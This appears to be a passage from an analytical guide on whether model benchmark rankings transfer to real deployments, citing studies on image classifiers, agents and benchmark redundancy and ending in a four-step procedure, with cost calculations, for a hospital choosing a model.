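The most thorough evidence on whether rankings carry over comes from older work on image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. On the new ImageNet images, accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Leads therefore grew slightly, which makes them safer than the rule above assumes.

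The ranking did change where scores were very close. The top model on the old ImageNet images, at 82.9%, came third on the new ones, and the model that had been fourth, at 82.5%, came first.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similar patterns in many other settings. For example, they compared models' accuracy on satellite images from the training years with their accuracy on later images, in the region where each model did worst. After they rescaled the accuracies, a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation between models.

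One exception came from medicine, where models had to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data and used different staining and imaging methods. Among models that were 95% accurate at the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can even make the correlation negative, so that models with higher test scores tend to perform worse elsewhere.

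The tumour detectors are an example of *underspecification*, in which models that perform equally well in training and on the test behave differently in other conditions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that models with equivalent test performance behaved differently under stress tests. They argued that developers should use stress tests to judge whether a model is credible.

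Models that score equally well can give different answers in individual cases, even when conditions stay the same. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that medical models of similar accuracy can give the same patient different diagnoses. How often this happens depends on how much their errors overlap. Two models that are each right in 90% of cases could be wrong about exactly the same patients, or only one of them could be wrong in as many as 20% of cases. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of tools that predict reoffending, concludes that disagreement may be far less severe than the worst case suggests.

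The strong correlations are also less useful to a buyer than they look, because researchers included very weak models as well as very good ones. Suppose the true abilities of a group of models have a standard deviation of 10 points and the error in their results has a standard deviation of 1 point. Ability then accounts for 99% of the variation in results. If a buyer shortlists the best few models, whose abilities have a standard deviation of only 1 point, ability accounts for half of the variation. A benchmark that reliably separates good models from bad ones can therefore be of little help in choosing among the best few.

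### Newer results for language models and agents

Rankings of language models agree more closely between some tests than others. *TRUEBench* (2025), a benchmark of workplace assistance, ranks models in much the same order as GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning, with correlations above 0.9. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena votes is lower, at 0.74. A company that wants an assistant its staff like using would therefore learn something from a vote that it couldn't learn from the knowledge and reasoning tests.

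*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compared how five models ranked on a test of long conversations in European languages and on other benchmarks. It used *Kendall's τ*, the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. The result was 0.60 for LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and 0.00 for BrowseComp, the web-search test. Five models make only ten pairs, so eight pairs kept their order on LMArena and five on BrowseComp. A difference of three pairs is weak evidence, but skill at web search is still a poor basis for choosing a multilingual chatbot.

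For agents, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six benchmarks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses the competition behind that paper's comparison of public and hidden tests. Teams in the competition built agents for maintaining industrial equipment. Public and hidden scores had a correlation of 0.69 among the 20 teams in the planning track but −0.13 among the 13 in the execution track, so a team's public score in the execution track was no guide to its hidden score.

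That result may be due more to the small tests, which had only 11 scenarios each, than to rankings failing to carry over. The public leader in the execution track fell from eight successes (72.73%) to five (45.45%). On 11 scenarios, the score of a system that succeeds 55% of the time has a standard error of 15 percentage points, so luck could easily have reordered the teams. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. All the teams also used the same model, Llama 3 70B, so the competition compared the code around the model and can't show how model rankings carry over.

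The winning team's lead of 0.227 points over the runner-up was too small to trust. When Patel and colleagues recalculated the results with 80 plausible combinations of weights, the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

Agents with similar overall scores can differ in ways that users would notice. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* describes a study in which turning on extended reasoning raised an agent's clarity score from 61% to 92% but did not change its scores for retrieving data and choosing the right sequence of agents. In another, two designs did about equally well on single questions, but one took 4.2 times as long as the other on the later turns of a conversation.

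A model can also lead because it was better prepared for the type of task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, became more consistent after every model had practised the type of task first. The ranking after practice is more relevant to a buyer that will train the model on its own work, but a buyer that will use the model as sold should count unfamiliarity with the work as a disadvantage.

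A comparison is also much safer if the test uses the buyer's own scaffold. In a study of the reliability of agent leaderboards, Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks match between two scaffolds, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of scientific programming, to 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. The web-browsing estimate is very uncertain (interval 0.004 to 0.577), but even the top of that range is too low for a buyer to trust a narrow lead measured on someone else's scaffold.

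### Why ten benchmarks aren't ten independent votes

Model developers often report dozens of scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) shows that many of these scores carry much of the same information, so a model's lead on most of them may reassure a buyer more than it should. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They then hid some of the known scores and predicted them best when they described each model with two numbers. One number represents general ability, and the other separates models that do relatively well on coding and long documents from those that do relatively well on competition maths and web search.

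Scores from five well-chosen benchmarks were enough to predict the rest of a model's known scores with a median error of 3.93 points. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the benchmarks using the same data and counted those five scores as predictions with no error. In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 models using only older models' scores and five of each new model's own, with a median error of 4.83 points.

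If the errors were normally distributed, the stricter result's median error of 4.83 points would put s, their standard deviation, at about 7. A model with a 5-point lead in predicted score would then actually score higher about 69% of the time, and one with a 15-point lead about 93%. But the real errors include more large misses than a normal distribution would, and a hospital's work probably differs more from public benchmarks than those benchmarks differ from one another. A buyer without its own data should therefore assume that s is at least 7.

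Correlated errors explain why extra benchmarks add so little. If n benchmarks have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to 1.2. If all ten consist of complete, well-written questions, they will all miss the same thing about a model that can't cope with missing details.

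Predicted scores were good enough for rough comparisons. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least 5 points apart, the completed leaderboard had them in the right order 92.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for all pairs that weren't tied. Zeng and Papailiopoulos stress that a benchmark whose scores they can predict may still be worth running, because it can show where a model fails. Their predictions were less accurate for benchmarks that no other benchmark closely resembled, so a buyer should run those.

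In a compatible result, Hardy and colleagues found that spreading the same number of tasks over nine agent benchmarks, rather than using one, raised the estimated reliability of model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75. Using about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. This is a good way to find a generally capable model, but a hospital that only wants a model for drug questions would do better to spend the money testing models on those questions.

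### Why scores are better for rejecting than approving

People who choose models for their work seem to use scores mainly to rule models out. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who worked in research, product development or policy. A low score was more likely to disqualify a model than a high score was to qualify it. One interviewee called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Another had never seen anyone base a decision to launch a product on a benchmark. Academic researchers were the exception, since beating the previous best score was often all they needed.

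Task scores are more useful for rejecting a model than for choosing one, because a deployed model has to be accurate, safe, fast and affordable. Failing at one of these is enough to reject it, but succeeding at one doesn't show that it meets the other requirements. Suppose 30% of candidates are suitable for a job, and that 95% of the suitable ones and half of the unsuitable ones score above 70% on a test. A model that scores below 70% then has only a 4% chance of being suitable. A model that scores above 70% has a 45% chance, which is higher than the initial 30% but still far too low to justify buying the model.

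Rejecting a model for a low score is safe only if the test gave it a fair chance. An agent that scored badly because the scaffold kept it from submitting its answers might do well with a different scaffold.

The interviews took place in 2024 with people in the United States whom the researchers found partly through personal recommendations, so they can't show how common these habits are. Later surveys suggest that many companies still don't rely on benchmarks. In the case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of teams evaluated their agents with user feedback, monitoring and comparisons on live traffic instead of a benchmark set. But companies that avoid benchmarks don't necessarily have a better method. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that 63% had little confidence that they could tell whether a new model improved the product. At 70.4%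 of the companies surveyed, developers did the testing as a side task.

### A procedure for choosing

A buyer can combine these findings in four steps:

1. Write down the limits that every model must meet, whatever its score. They might cover privacy, response time, cost per accepted result and, for recurring work, pass^k.
2. Use task scores, weighted by the buyer's own mix of tasks, to drop the models that are far behind. With s = 5, a model that trails by 15 points has about a 2% chance of being better.
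3. Stop and take the leader if its lead is large compared with s, the test used the scaffold that the buyer will use, the leader meets the other limits, and errors are cheap and reversible.
4. Otherwise, pay for the measurement that is most likely to change the choice.

Errors have to be reversible as well as minor because the buyer accepts some chance of choosing the wrong model. If a tool for summarising meetings works poorly, the company can switch models next month, and the first weeks of use will have tested the model under deployment conditions.

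| Choice | What to do |
|---|---|
| Summaries of internal meetings, 15-point lead, same scaffold, staff correct mistakes | Take the leader |
| Coding agent, 15-point lead in another company's scaffold | Run both models on some of the buyer's own tasks in its own scaffold |
| Drug tool, 5-point lead on complete questions | Test both on real questions with missing details |
| Agent that orders medication, any lead | Measure dangerous orders separately, and keep a pharmacist's approval |

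The same assumptions that give the probability rule also show how much a measurement could be worth. If the buyer takes the leader without further testing, its average loss compared with always knowing the better model is

L = s√2 [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], with z = d / (s√2)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The formula multiplies the chance of choosing wrongly by the average size of the mistake. With s = 5, L is 1.0 point for a 5-point lead and 0.04 points for a 15-point lead.

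At 400 questions a day, the hospital's nurses ask 146,000 questions a year. A loss of 1.0 point means about 1,460 fewer good answers. If each is worth $5 in saved time, the hospital should pay up to $7,300 to find out which model is better. With a 15-point lead, the same information is worth only about $315, so a $3,000 trial would be a waste of money. A real trial is worth less than these limits because it can also give the wrong answer. (This calculation covers only saved time, so a risk of serious harm can justify a trial that it would reject.)

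Another measurement of a kind the buyer already has is unlikely to change the choice. Mansouri and Arai tested this on 187 materials by adding one measurement to the formation energy. Adding a different calculation of the band gap let them decide 72.0% of cases, with 0.54% of all cases decided wrongly. Adding a measurement that closely resembled formation energy let them decide only 15.1%, with 3.69% wrong. The band-gap calculation was an obvious choice because it had a correlation of 0.98 with the answer. A hospital seldom has such an obvious choice, but it can still see that a third medical exam would add less than a test with incomplete questions.

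*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) looks for the smallest change of conditions under which two candidate models disagree. The hospital could use a simple version of this idea by replaying 400 recorded questions to both models and, as in shadow running, having pharmacists grade only the cases where the advice differs. The other cases can't affect which model is more accurate.

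Suppose the advice differs on 60 questions, and A is right on 38 of them, B on 15 and neither on 7. A leads by 23 questions out of 400, or about 6 percentage points. If the two models were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur well under 1% of the time. The pharmacists have graded only 60 pairs of answers instead of 400. They still don't know how often both models gave the same wrong advice on the other 340 questions, so they should grade a random sample of those before any nurse uses A.
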